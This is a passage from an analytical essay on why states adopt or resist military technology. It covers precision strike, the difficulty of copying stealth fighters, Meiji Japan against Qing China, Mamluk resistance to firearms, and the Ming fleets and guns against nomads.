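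Precision strike shows how a large lead can push rivals towards these alternatives. It uses satellites and aircraft to find targets and guided weapons to hit them, and the United States used it to rout Iraq's army in 1991. Horowitz and Schwartz, in *To compete or strategically retreat* (2025), note that precision strike spread slowly, although prominent realist theories would have predicted rapid imitation. In *Stealth and Scale* (2024), they describe data on eight technologies, including satellites, submarines and cruise missiles, in which the United States has kept a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. They attribute the slow spread of precision strike to its expense, the need to acquire several technologies at once, and the shortage of trained people and suitable doctrine.

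Their statistical analysis also suggests that the American lead deterred some countries from trying to match it. Iran is a likely example. It felt threatened and responded, but mostly with different weapons. A former commander of its Revolutionary Guards said that the enemy's technological advantage left asymmetric warfare as the only way to confront it.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

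*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the most advanced weapons are now difficult to copy, though weapons were not around 1900. Horowitz, by contrast, has written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and Waltz expected the weapons of the main powers to become much the same.

Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Because parts can interfere with one another, the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion, although most of those pairs never interact. Software adds to the complexity, having grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

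Complex military technology costs more to copy because the imitator needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, test sites and experienced staff that allow it to use what it learns. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to cut them.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The United States ran into this problem when it tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. Few records of the process survived from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

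The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers. Germany had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships when *Dreadnought* appeared, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the design. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. German firms were building good turbines by 1910–11, and Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British plate. At Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

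China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine. Yet when the J-20 entered service in 2017, the Gillis judged it easier to detect than the American F-22, and it still lacked the engine its designers had intended. It was not very cheap either, at an estimated $100–120 million each against $143 million for the F-22. (The article calls this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.)

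The comparison is imperfect because a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in more than complexity. China may also have wanted an aircraft for a different job, so some departures from the F-22 may not be failures to copy it. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley points out that export controls and patents also slow China down. He adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a state can acquire a weapon it cannot make. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the original article.

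The evidence on the J-20 also stops in 2018, and by the 2021 Zhuhai air show J-20s were flying with Chinese engines. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of China's current military capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. By 2024, Horowitz and Schwartz considered Chinese weapons on a par with American ones in many areas. The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it would fail, and this has held up reasonably well for fighters.

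It holds less well for cheaper weapons. Commercial satellites, better manufacturing and widely available guidance technology now allow much poorer forces to carry out basic precision strikes. According to Horowitz and Schwartz, Ukraine could produce four million drones a year by late 2024, and the Houthis in Yemen were attacking ships with Iranian drones and their own derivatives. For these weapons *k* has fallen steeply, but a rival to the F-22 is still enormously expensive to build.

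### What Japan and China bought and changed

China and Japan are a better test of whether pressure is enough to produce adoption, because both faced the same Western powers in the mid-nineteenth century. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and took Hong Kong. An American squadron sailed into Edo Bay in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Both countries then signed treaties that took away their control of tariffs and exempted foreigners from their courts.

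China seemed better prepared than Japan to respond. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) point out in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* that the Qing emperor governed through a single bureaucracy. Japan had some 260 domains with their own armies and taxes, and the shogun directly ruled only about 15 per cent of the country.

From 1861 Chinese officials pursued a programme called Self-Strengthening. They built the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou Shipyard, founded naval academies, opened mines and had Western technical books translated. Most of the effort went into weapons and the industries that supplied them. Provincial officials led much of it and could pay for it partly with the *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit that the court had let the provinces collect during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64. But they needed the court's approval to create new administrative bodies, and the court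 encouraged scholars to criticise powerful provincial officials so that none became too strong. Railways also met popular hostility, and China's first working line, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest.

Japan bought foreign weapons too, but it also rebuilt its state. After four domains led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868, the new Meiji government turned Japan's domains into prefectures. Between 1871 and 1873 it introduced a national currency, a land tax, public schooling and conscription. It disarmed the samurai and converted their stipends into government bonds. From 1876 the prefectures had to send their surplus revenue to the finance ministry, which let the central government decide how much the whole country spent on defence.

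These reforms were unpopular in Japan, as railways were in China. Peasants rose against the land tax, conscription and schools in 1873–74. Some believed that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it to foreigners by telegraph. Samurai also rebelled, most seriously in Satsuma in 1877. The government crushed the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's value.

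China and Japan fought over Korea in 1894–95. China had two German-built ironclads that were larger and better armoured than any Japanese ship. They belonged to the Beiyang, or northern, Fleet, which met the Japanese near the mouth of the Yalu River in September 1894. China lost five ships and Japan none. Japan's cruisers were faster and many had quick-firing guns, which partly explains the result. But the ironclads survived hundreds of hits, and they were short of explosive shells for their biggest guns. China had bought no major warship for the fleet since 1888.

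China's other regional fleets stayed largely out of the war. When the Beiyang Fleet surrendered at Weihaiwei in February 1895, a Chinese officer reportedly asked the Japanese to return a ship because it belonged to Guangdong province, which had taken no part in the fighting. On land, Japan's conscripts had already taken the fortress of Port Arthur in a day. China gave up Taiwan and paid a huge indemnity. Japan repaired the captured ironclad *Zhenyuan* and used it against Russia ten years later.

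### State power and the direction of threats

Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, offers a general explanation for such differences. A vulnerable state has a reason to copy the leading powers, but how far it can do so depends on how well it can extract and mobilise resources from its own society. This depends on its institutions, and on nationalism and ideology, which affect how willingly people pay and serve.

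The Qing government had little capacity to raise taxes. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's Little Divergence*, trace this weakness to China's size. An emperor could not watch distant officials closely, so they could extort money from taxpayers. To avoid provoking revolt, he had to keep taxes low and government small.

State power explains less about Japan. In 1853 Japan had no national treasury or army, so its central government was weaker than China's by this measure. It had to build the power to extract resources while under foreign pressure, which leaves open why it succeeded when China did not.

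In Koyama and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on a country's size and the direction of the threats it faces. The model represents a country as a line that enemies can attack from one end or both. A government's power is greatest at its capital and weakens with distance, so the government must build much more power at the centre to hold a remote frontier. The cost rises with the square of the power built.

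In the paper's numerical example, China is 18 units long and Japan is 2. Each unit yields 10 in tax. Any government has a fixed cost of 10, and its power falls by 8 for each unit of distance from its capital. At first China faces one severe threat, from the northern steppe. A central government near that frontier can stop the threat and keep about 136 of the 180 it collects in tax.

With an equal threat at the other end, such as the European navies posed, a single Chinese government would have to defend both frontiers from the middle, at a cost of about 770, more than four times its revenue. Two governments, one near each frontier, could manage the same defence and together have about 92 left over, so China does better to divide authority.

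Japan is better off under one government. Two governments would each collect 10 and spend it all on fixed costs, leaving nothing for defence. A single government would collect 20, pay the fixed cost once and be able to withstand threats more than four times as strong as two governments could.

The model assumes that a government can impose unpopular reforms only where it has some power. In a short country, a government strong enough to defend both ends already has power everywhere in between. In a long country with a government near each frontier, the interior lies beyond the reach of both, and reform requires further spending. Small size helps only up to a point, because a very small state cannot pay for its defence at all. Koyama and colleagues place Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu in this group.

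This fits much of what happened, including the authority the Qing court gave coastal viceroys over fleets and foreign affairs. But the result depends heavily on how fast power declines with distance. Railways and telegraphs reduce that decline, and China was slow to build them, so part of its handicap came from its own failure to adopt. The Taiping Rebellion is a more serious complication, because it forced the court to give the provinces armies and revenue in the 1850s, and Japan suffered nothing on that scale. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from size, the rebellion, or the fears of a Manchu dynasty that ruled a mostly Chinese population.

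### Whether Japan had a choice

Dafoe treats Japan's change of course after 1853 as one of the clearest cases of forced adoption. Severe pressure does not always have this effect. China lost two wars to Western powers between 1839 and 1860 and gave up 600,000 square kilometres to Russia in 1858, but it adopted mainly military technology until after 1895. The court announced reforms like Japan's only in 1901, and the dynasty fell in 1912.

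China's experience supports the claim that states which fail to adopt risk defeat or domination. China bought weapons without rebuilding its institutions, and it suffered defeat, lost territory and had to accept other states' terms. One of the rivals that defeated it was Japan, a neighbour that had reformed. Siam, now Thailand, is a partial exception. It kept its independence with a much weaker army than Japan's, helped by its position between British and French possessions, but had to give up large territories to both.

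Japan's leaders also had less choice than the change of government in 1868 suggests. Koyama and colleagues describe a shogunate that had already begun to modernise its navy and had approved the first railway before it fell. By 1866–67 it was also planning to centralise the country, and its opponents acted against it partly because they feared it would succeed. If the shogunate had won the civil war, Japan would probably still have tried to build a central state and a modern army. This is good evidence that foreign pressure decided the direction of policy, regardless of who governed.

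Japan's attempt could have failed. If the government had lost to the Satsuma rebels in 1877, or failed to collect its land tax, it would have faced the same foreign warships with much less to oppose them. Military pressure gave Japan and China a strong reason to adopt, but it could not supply the revenue, trained officers or obedience that adoption required. For the same reason, arms purchases are a poor measure of adoption, and anyone who had counted armoured ships in 1890 would have wrongly concluded that China was ahead.

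## Resistance by a ruling army, the case of the Mamluks and firearms

Nineteenth-century China and Japan struggled to pay for new forces and reorganise around them. Elsewhere the main obstacle has been *h*, the loss that a new weapon could cause the people who hold power. The best-known example is the Mamluk Sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria from the mid-thirteenth century until the Ottoman Empire conquered it in 1516–17. The sultanate's rulers were cavalrymen, and infantry with guns threatened to make cavalry less important.

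### Slave soldiers who ruled

Mamluks were slave soldiers. Traders brought them as boys from north of the Black Sea and from the Caucasus, and the sultan or one of his emirs (senior commanders) paid for years of training. The ablest became emirs, and emirs made and overthrew sultans. Mamluks' sons, who were born free, did not normally inherit a place in the elite, so each generation had to buy and train the next.

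Mamluk training centred on *furusiyya*, the arts of the mounted warrior. *Western vs. Eastern Way of War in the Late Medieval Near East* (Zouache, 2015) describes exercises with the bow, lance, sword and mace, and games of polo. It adds that nobody knows what share of mamluks completed the course set out in the manuals, and that standards slipped in several periods. Still, this cavalry had beaten the Mongols and the Crusaders in the thirteenth century. The historian Ibn Khaldun, who lived under Mamluk rule, thought Providence had sent such men to rescue Islam.

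A mamluk's pay, rank and share in government depended on a skill that took years to acquire, whereas a recruit could learn to fire a handgun in about a week.

Ayalon (1956), in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, argued that the sultanate fell to the Ottomans because the Mamluks' pride in traditional warfare, and their interest in preserving it, kept handguns marginal while the Ottomans adopted them. Irwin (2000), in *Under Western Eyes*, a history of Mamluk studies, says the book was massively influential and left an image of "hidebound chivalrous Mamluks doomed by new technology," though he does not think it is Ayalon's best work.

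Ayalon wrote that by about the middle of the fifteenth century the Mamluks could see quite clearly that firearms were revolutionary. In terms of the adoption condition, they had a fair idea of *a*, the advantage the weapon offered, but *h* held them back.

### Cannon first, handguns much later

The Mamluks were quick to adopt cannon. One chronicle reports many on the walls of Karak, in modern Jordan, during a siege in 1342, and another reports that the governor of Damascus mounted them on his citadel in 1352. Ayalon distrusted both reports because their authors wrote long afterwards. Ibn Kathir, a contemporary who described the siege of Karak at length, mentions catapults but no cannon. The earliest use Ayalon accepted was in December 1366, when an emir fired on his rivals near the citadel of Cairo. By 1389–90 cannon were prominent in the sieges of Cairo and Damascus.

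Ayalon believed that the Mamluks had artillery about sixty years before the Ottomans. The gap now looks much shorter, since Zouache dates the first Ottoman artillery to the later fourteenth century as well. In any case, cannon on walls did not threaten the horsemen's rank, whereas handguns were more of a threat because they required a body of infantry with its own officers and pay.

The Mamluks first met large numbers of handguns in their war of 1485–91 with the Ottomans over Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey. They won the war's main battles. In March 1486 they routed an Ottoman army outside Adana and took its commander, the Ottoman sultan's son-in-law, to Cairo as a prisoner. Two years later Ottoman ships used cannon to block the coast road into Cilicia, but a storm broke the blockade, and the Mamluks marched through and won again.

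The Mamluks began to copy the Ottomans' guns even though their own cavalry had just beaten an army that used them. In 1490, about five years after the war began, Sultan Qaytbay watched a display by newly trained handgunners and sent them to the front, according to the chronicler Ibn Iyas. Some of them were sons of mamluks, who had little standing in the cavalry elite to lose.

Irwin returned to the subject in 2004 and concluded that the sources contain abundant evidence of early adoption of firearms, which Zouache accepts. Archaeologists have also found powder horns and bullets in the citadel of Damascus, but the bullets may date from after the Ottoman conquest.

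### The young sultan's gunmen

Qaytbay's son, al-Nasir Muhammad, came to the throne in 1496. In 1497 powerful emirs twice besieged him in the citadel of Cairo, and both times a unit of black slaves with handguns helped save him. Afterwards he had these gunmen march in front of him when he rode through the city.

According to the chronicler Ibn al-Himsi, in February 1498 the sultan allowed the unit's commander, Faraj Allah, to wear clothes and headgear reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a white Circassian slave. Mamluks took up arms and killed Faraj Allah and about 50 of his 500 men, losing only two. The sultan's advisers persuaded him to stop arming black slaves, and he promised to sell the ones he had. Assassins killed the sultan in October, but emirs had been trying to depose him since early in his reign, so his murder is weak evidence of opposition to guns.

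The attack on the gunmen is the best direct evidence that *h* was real, and it suggests that *h* was more than a dislike of firearms. The unit had been fighting for the sultan for a year, and the mamluks attacked it when its commander received the marks of their rank. Race also played a part, and money probably did too, since the new infantry and the cavalry drew on the same treasury. The emirs had another reason to worry, because a sultan with cheap and loyal gunmen was harder to overthrow. The adoption condition treats domestic power-holders as a single group, but here the sultan gained from the new weapon and the emirs lost.

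The resistance did not last. By August 1498 the governor of Damascus was training a large group of black gunmen to keep public order. Qansuh al-Ghawri, who became sultan in 1501, sent 500 black gunmen to western Arabia in 1503. He later formed another handgun corps from sons of mamluks, Turkomans, Persians and sailors. Its first task was to fight the Portuguese, who had reached the Indian Ocean in 1498 and threatened the sultanate's trade and the holy cities. He also had cannon cast, while reviving the traditional cavalry exercises.

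All these handgunners came from outside the cavalry elite, and the sultan used many of them far from the Ottoman frontier. This probably made them easier for the cavalry to accept, but it also gave the two arms few chances to practise fighting together.

### The bow and the handgun compared

Ayalon assumes that the Mamluks would have fought better with guns. The essay *Mounted Archery and Firearms* objects that he never examined the technology of either mounted archery or gunpowder weapons, and questions whether Mamluk archery was inferior to guns.

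Around 1500, a single soldier was no better off with a handgun than with a bow. A professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a man with a handgun fired once a minute at best and less accurately. The archer could also shoot from a moving horse, where reloading a gun was impossible. But bullets pierced metal armour better than arrows did, and almost anyone could use a gun. It took six gunners to match one archer's rate of fire, but a commander could train all six in a week, while an archer took years to train.

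The Mamluks therefore had good reason to keep their best soldiers on horseback. Cavalry elsewhere hardly used guns in battle at the time, and dismounting an expert archer to do a job that a recruit could learn in a week would have been wasteful. Ayalon took the absence of high-ranking mamluks among the gunmen as a sign of contempt for the weapon, but these reasons could also explain it. A sensible ruler would have kept the archers and added a large force of cheap infantry.

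The Mamluks needed such a force more as time went on. The historian Ulrich Haarmann estimated that their elite cavalry fell from 12,000 men in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth, a period of plague and economic decline. They could not replace these men quickly because each had to be bought abroad and trained for years.

### How the Ottomans protected their gunners

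Gunners needed protection from cavalry while they reloaded. In the 1420s the Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia, chained wagons together into a movable wall, mounted cannon on them and placed their gunmen behind. The Hungarians soon adopted this wagon fort. When the Ottomans faced it in the Balkans in 1443–44, they could not break through or get around it, and they nearly lost the war.

By the second battle of Kosovo in 1448, the Ottoman sultan Murad II had his own wagon fort, with gunmen behind it. The Ottomans later built their battle tactics around it. The wagons and gunmen held the centre while cavalry on both wings tried to drive the enemy towards the guns.

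The gunmen were Janissaries, an infantry corps that the Ottomans had founded in the fourteenth century. Like the Mamluks, they were unfree soldiers, and by this time most had been conscripted as boys from Christian families in the empire. The sultan therefore had a trusted infantry force before he had handguns to give it. The corps grew from about 5,000 men in the mid-fifteenth century to 10,000 at the start of the sixteenth. Some 50,000 cavalrymen, who served in return for grants of land, kept their place on the wings of the army. Guns strengthened one established group without displacing the other, so *h* was small.

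Muslim Heritage's *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History* credits the pragmatism of Ottoman rulers with making firearms relatively easy to adopt. It was easier for them to be pragmatic because they did not have to create a new class of soldier to carry the guns. *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (Agoston 2014) points out that the Ottomans also made their own weapons and munitions.

The Ottomans also had a better chance to learn than the Mamluks, because they had seen in battle what the Hungarians could do with a wagon fort. The Mamluks had no Balkan neighbour to learn from. It is uncertain whether the Ottomans used wagon forts against them in the war of 1485–91. If they did not, the Mamluks learned little from their victories in that war about the army they would face a generation later.

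### Marj Dabiq and Raydaniyya

In August 1514 the Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated the Safavids, Persia's new dynasty, at Chaldiran, where their cavalry could not get past his wagons. Rumours of an Ottoman attack were soon common in Cairo. In February 1516 al-Ghawri ordered 200 cannon to Alexandria, in case the Ottomans came by sea.

The Ottomans came by land and met the Mamluk army at Marj Dabiq, north of Aleppo, on 24 August 1516. A Venetian consul reported that the Mamluks had brought 25 to 30 cannon from Egypt, but they had no wagon fort to put them in. The Ottoman sultan, Selim, stood behind about 10,000 infantry, with a line of gun carts chained together in front of them. The Mamluks lost, and their sultan, al-Ghawri, died.

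The new sultan, Tuman Bay, immediately tried to copy the Ottoman method. He had 100 wagons and some cannon brought to Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, and waited there for Selim. He lost in January 1517, and the Ottomans hanged him in April.

Historians have since questioned how much of this was due to firearms. Agoston notes that general histories often cite both battles as cases where guns were decisive, and he treats that as a claim to test against the details of each battle. Some of those details are uncertain, including the number of gun carts Selim had at Marj Dabiq. One account gives 300. Ibn Tulun, a historian who watched the Ottomans enter Damascus that autumn, counted thirty wagons and twenty "fortresses on wheels". Selim may have left some carts elsewhere, but these fifty are only a sixth of the number in the first account.

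The number of Ottoman handguns is also in doubt. According to some accounts, most of the infantry in Selim's centre had them, but Géza Dávid, a historian of the Ottoman army, holds that most Janissaries carried firearms only by the second half of the sixteenth century. If he is right, wagons and cannon probably mattered more at Marj Dabiq than the handguns Ayalon focused on.

The Ottomans had other advantages. HistoryNet cites Ottoman estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 men for the Mamluk army, and puts the Ottoman army at 60,000 to 100,000. Even by the figures most favourable to the Mamluks, they were outnumbered at least two to one. The Mamluks were also betrayed. According to Warrior Maven's *This Is the Battle That Changed the Middle East Forever*, the governor of Aleppo, Kha'ir Bey, who commanded the left wing, called for a retreat during the battle and spread rumours among the troops. The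 website is a weak source for a sixteenth-century battle, but Selim later made Kha'ir Bey governor of Egypt, which supports the story.

Chance may have helped cause the war. In *Book Challenges Readers To Witness History Sans the Modern Lens*, Wray reviews a collection of essays on the events of 1516 and quotes its judgement that "spontaneous and unforeseeable events converged" to produce the battle.

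### Shortages of metal and powder

A different explanation for the Mamluks' weakness in firearms is a lack of materials. Irwin reports that Shai Har-El, who studied the war of 1485–91, thought their main problem was a shortage of resources such as wood and iron. Neither Har-El nor Carl Petry, another historian of the period, seems to have thought the Mamluks' defeat was inevitable.

Al-Ghawri's search for supplies supports Har-El. In 1509 an official sent him stones from Aqaba that supposedly contained copper, but they yielded almost none when smelted. Two years later, when someone found saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, near Karak, the sultan rewarded the finder and ordered much more of it dug up. A Mamluk envoy complained that Venice had promised artillery and failed to send it.

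From 1507, the Ottomans supplied the Mamluks with wood and copper to help them fight the Portuguese. The sultanate depended on war materials from the state that would destroy it nine years after the shipments began. Apart from any question of pride, this dependence limited its ability to adopt firearms.

A shortage of materials cannot fully explain the Mamluk defeat at Marj Dabiq. If Ibn Iyas's figure for Alexandria is right, al-Ghawri sent about seven times as many cannon to guard the port as he took to Syria. Within five months of the defeat, Tuman Bay found 100 wagons. The Mamluks could apparently have built some kind of wagon fort before August 1516, and they had had two years since Chaldiran to learn its value.

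### Whether the Mamluks refused, and what their defeat proves

The Mamluks adopted firearms but failed to integrate them into their main army. They had cannon by the 1360s and handgun units by 1490, though they took up handguns several decades later than the Ottomans. Their handgunners belonged to low-status units, and most of their cannon guarded fixed positions. By the time they had a way to protect gunners in the open, it was too late to practise it.

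Ayalon's explanation accounts for part of this. The killings of 1498 show that the cavalry would use force to protect its rank, which helps explain why sultans recruited gunmen from outsiders. His explanation accounts less well for the lack of a wagon fort, because the cavalry would still have had its place on the wings, much as it did in the Ottoman army. Inexperience and confidence left over from the last war are likelier reasons. Ibn Iyas wrote that each Mamluk horseman was worth at least a thousand Ottoman infantrymen.

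The sultanate's fall is weak evidence that rivalry makes adoption unavoidable. A state that lagged behind a dangerous neighbour did lose its independence, but the Mamluks were also outnumbered and betrayed. Their earlier victories show that cavalry could defeat an Ottoman army equipped with handguns, at least when the Ottomans were busy in the Balkans and treated the war as secondary. At Raydaniyya, the Mamluks lost despite having wagons and cannon.

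*Introduction of firearms to the land of Aladdin* (Crow, 2009) describes the Safavids, like the Mamluks, as far more reluctant than the Ottomans to adopt firearms. Both lost to Selim's wagon fort, but the Safavids could retreat to the Iranian plateau and destroy the crops and supplies that an invader would need. Their ruler, Shah Ismail, ordered 50 gun wagons modelled on Ottoman ones that had fallen into a river during the campaign of 1514. In 1528 the Safavids used a wagon fort to defeat the Uzbeks, their enemies to the east.

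The Ottomans had about five years to learn from the Hungarians, and the Safavids had fourteen between their defeat at Chaldiran and their victory over the Uzbeks. The Mamluks had only five months between Marj Dabiq and Raydaniyya, and no mountains to retreat behind. Tuman Bay copied his enemy's weapons faster than the Ottomans or Safavids had, but he had no time to train an army to use them.

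## Weak or different threats in Ming China and Tokugawa Japan

Ming China (1368–1644) and Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) abandoned less technology than the usual stories about them suggest. People who doubt that rivalry forces states to adopt technology cite these two states more often than the Mamluks, who had a dangerous neighbour but too little time to learn from it. Both states seem to have turned away from technology and then lasted for another two centuries. China stopped sending its great fleets into the Indian Ocean in 1433, and Japan, in a well-known account, gave up the gun under the Tokugawa shoguns.

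### The Ming fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. According to Chinese records, the first had 317 ships and more than 27,000 men. The records also put the length of the largest ships at over 130 metres, which many historians doubt because a wooden hull that long would probably have broken up in the open ocean.

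No foreign navy made fleets of this size necessary. The Yongle emperor, who sent the first six, had taken the throne from his nephew in 1402, and envoys bringing tribute from distant kings helped him look like a rightful ruler. Soldiers from the fleets captured a pirate chief in Sumatra in 1407 and a king in Ceylon a few years later, but they were spreading Chinese influence, not defending China from attack. In the adoption condition, the voyages' benefit falls mostly under *r*, the prestige gain, so the court could end them without endangering the country.

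The voyages were also expensive. No reliable total survives, but the court funded the ships, crews and gifts while also paying for a war in Vietnam, a new capital at Beijing and five campaigns that Yongle personally led against the Mongols. Trade recovered part of the cost, and the court paid some of its officials and soldiers in pepper. In 1421 Yongle imprisoned Xia Yuanji, his minister of finance, for objecting to another Mongolian campaign. Yongle died on campaign in 1424, and his son released Xia and suspended the voyages. Yongle's grandson sent one last fleet, which returned in 1433.

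Court politics made a revival of the voyages unlikely. Palace eunuchs, who owed their power to the emperor's favour, ran the voyages, and Zheng He was one of them. The civil officials who competed with them for influence regarded the fleets as a eunuchs' extravagance. The main military danger also lay in the north. In 1449, sixteen years after the voyages stopped, the Mongols captured the emperor at Tumu, roughly 100 kilometres from Beijing. His capture helps explain why later governments spent their money on walls and garrisons rather than fleets.

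The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, partly to deprive pirates and defeated rivals of support on the coast. People often connect the ban with the end of Zheng He's voyages, but it was in force throughout his career. Smugglers ignored it, and when officials enforced it harshly in the late 1540s, smuggling turned into large-scale raiding. In 1567 the court let merchants sail legally from a port in Fujian.

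So the court gave up state voyages to distant seas, and shipwrights probably lost the knowledge of how to build the largest ships, since nobody ordered any more. But China still had merchants, shipyards and coastal squadrons, and the squadrons drove Portuguese ships away from the mouth of the Pearl River in 1521 and 1522. Guns followed a different course. The historian Tonio Andrade reports in *The Gunpowder Age* that the Ming aimed to arm about a tenth of their soldiers with guns in 1380 and nearly a third in 1466, a generation after the last voyage.

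### Guns against horsemen

Chase (2003), in *Firearms*, asks why Europeans perfected the gun when the Chinese had invented it. He thinks the important difference was which enemies they faced. Early guns were ineffective against the nomads of the steppe and the desert, so states that mainly feared nomads had the least use for guns. Like Hoffman, Chase finds constant war an insufficient explanation, because almost every region able to make guns was at war most of the time. The main exception was Japan after 1615.

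Mongolia probably had no more than two million people in 1206, but every man could ride and shoot a bow, and the women and children could manage the herds while the men fought. The Mongols had no cities to besiege, so an enemy could force them to submit only by taking their flocks. These grazed far out on the grassland, where an invading army found no farms to feed it. In battle the Mongols shot from a distance and closed in only when confident of winning, so they seldom gave gunners as dense a target as a square of pikemen. De Re Militari's *Firearms*, a review of Chase's book, adds that early guns were virtually useless on horseback and that infantry was too slow to counter light cavalry.

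Chase's argument means that a state in great danger can sensibly decline a weapon that a safer state buys. Suppose one state has a 0.9 chance (*q*) of war with nomads, but guns would raise its chance of winning by only 0.02. With stakes of 100, the guns are worth 1.8 to it, less than the cost of 5 used earlier. Another state has only a 0.4 chance of war, but its enemies fight on foot, and guns would raise its chance of winning by 0.2. The guns are worth 8 to that state, so it buys them.

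This theory can be tested because a country's distance from the steppe does not depend on how many guns it has. Western Europe and Japan faced no nomads, and guns developed fastest there. Russia and the Ottoman Empire faced nomads on their eastern borders but not their western ones, and developed guns more slowly. The Middle East, India and China worried most about nomads and tended to neglect guns. This order fits the theory, but it rests on a handful of regions, and Chase himself counts the Ottomans among the three most successful makers and users of guns.

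The theory also fits the open steppe better than the frontier. Guns helped save Beijing after the disaster at Tumu. From the late 1560s, the Ming general Qi Jiguang stationed gunners in towers along the Great Wall and in wagon brigades. The wagons protected gunners while they reloaded, much as Hussite wagons had, but they could not catch horsemen who rode away.

Andrade gives two other reasons why European guns pulled ahead in the late fifteenth century. China fought fewer wars in the century after Tumu. Chinese cities also had walls of rammed earth, often more than ten metres thick, which could absorb shot that would have brought down a medieval European wall. Chinese founders therefore gained little by casting bigger cannon. Like Chase, Andrade attributes the neglect of guns to how little Chinese rulers stood to gain from better ones, and neither has to assume that the rulers disliked guns.

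### Foreign guns in Ming and Qing armies

When the Portuguese reached the Chinese coast in the 1510s, their guns were better than Chinese ones. The Chinese called them "Frankish guns", and according to Peter Frankopan's review of Andrade's book, the philosopher and general Wang Yangming and his protégés praised them in poems. Ming arsenals were making their own version in the 1520s, within a few years of the clashes on the Pearl River.

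According to Imperial & Global Forum's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), another review of Andrade, the armies of China, Japan and Korea all integrated the musket in the late sixteenth century, the period of the war that began when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. A Chinese military manual of 1644, which Chase quotes, ranked the Ottoman musket first and the European one second, and described most older Chinese firearms as no longer effective.

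The Ming also acquired heavy cannon like those on Dutch and English ships. In 1626 these guns helped them beat off the Manchus, a people from beyond the Great Wall, at the fortress of Ningyuan. Five years later the Manchus were casting similar cannon with the help of Chinese craftsmen. Each side was adopting a weapon that had just hurt it, as the forcing argument predicts. The Manchu ruler proclaimed the Qing dynasty in 1636. Adopting the cannon did not save the Ming, who lost Beijing to rebels in 1644. The Manchus then drove out the rebels and made the city their capital.

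Andrade argues that Chinese forces were equal to European ones in the seventeenth century, and cites their victories over the Dutch and the Russians. The economic historian Peer Vries (2017), in *The Age of Gunpowder*, doubts that these fights can support such a broad claim. He calls the infantry battles that Andrade discusses skirmishes, since none involved more than a couple of hundred Europeans. The Europeans were outnumbered in three of the four, and Korean musketeers did much of the fighting in two. Vries also objects that after 1600 military technology flowed only from the West to China.

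His second objection weakens the case for Chinese innovation but strengthens the case for Chinese adoption, because an army that keeps borrowing its enemies' guns is adopting technology under pressure. China borrowed less completely at sea. A Ming official complained that "Dutch ships are like mountains" while Chinese ships were like anthills. Andrade accepts that China lagged in warships and fortress design, although its commanders gradually adopted features of both.

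### The long eighteenth-century peace

Andrade thinks a serious military gap between China and Europe opened only in the middle of the eighteenth century. In 1755–59 the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, the last powerful nomads on their frontier. He calls the years from 1760 to 1839 the Great Qing Peace, when Chinese armies fought little and had little reason to adopt new methods. European armies kept fighting and improving. When Britain attacked in 1839, its outnumbered forces won nearly every battle.

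Peace cannot be the only reason for the gap between Qing and British forces. Andrade himself attributes much of Britain's victory to industrialisation and to experimental science in gunnery. If the Qing had been at war throughout, they might have kept up with European armies of 1760 but still fallen behind those of 1839.

Vries makes the more serious objection that the Qing peace was not very peaceful. The invasions of Burma in 1765–69 were a disaster, those of Vietnam in 1788–89 went badly, and the campaign against Nepal in 1791–92 was unimpressive. None of these wars led to reform. In 1809–10 the government had to ask the British and the Portuguese for help against pirates, yet it did hardly anything to modernise its army or navy before the 1840s. Vries blames negligence, arrogance and unwillingness as well as a lack of money.

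Failure in war is not enough to make a state adopt better weapons, or the Qing would have begun reforming in the 1770s. The best defence of Andrade's argument is that the wars in Burma and Vietnam took place far from the heart of the empire. The Qing chose to send armies there, and when the campaigns failed they could withdraw without fear that a Burmese or Vietnamese army would march on Beijing, so *V* in the adoption condition was low.

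That defence works for Burma but not for Britain. By 1800 the British controlled much of India and had the strongest navy in the world. Their embassy of 1793 had given the Qianlong emperor modern field guns and a model of a large warship. The court therefore had some means of noticing the growing danger, but it did not expect an attack. Vries points out that even defeat in the Opium War did not at first alert the government to the threat.

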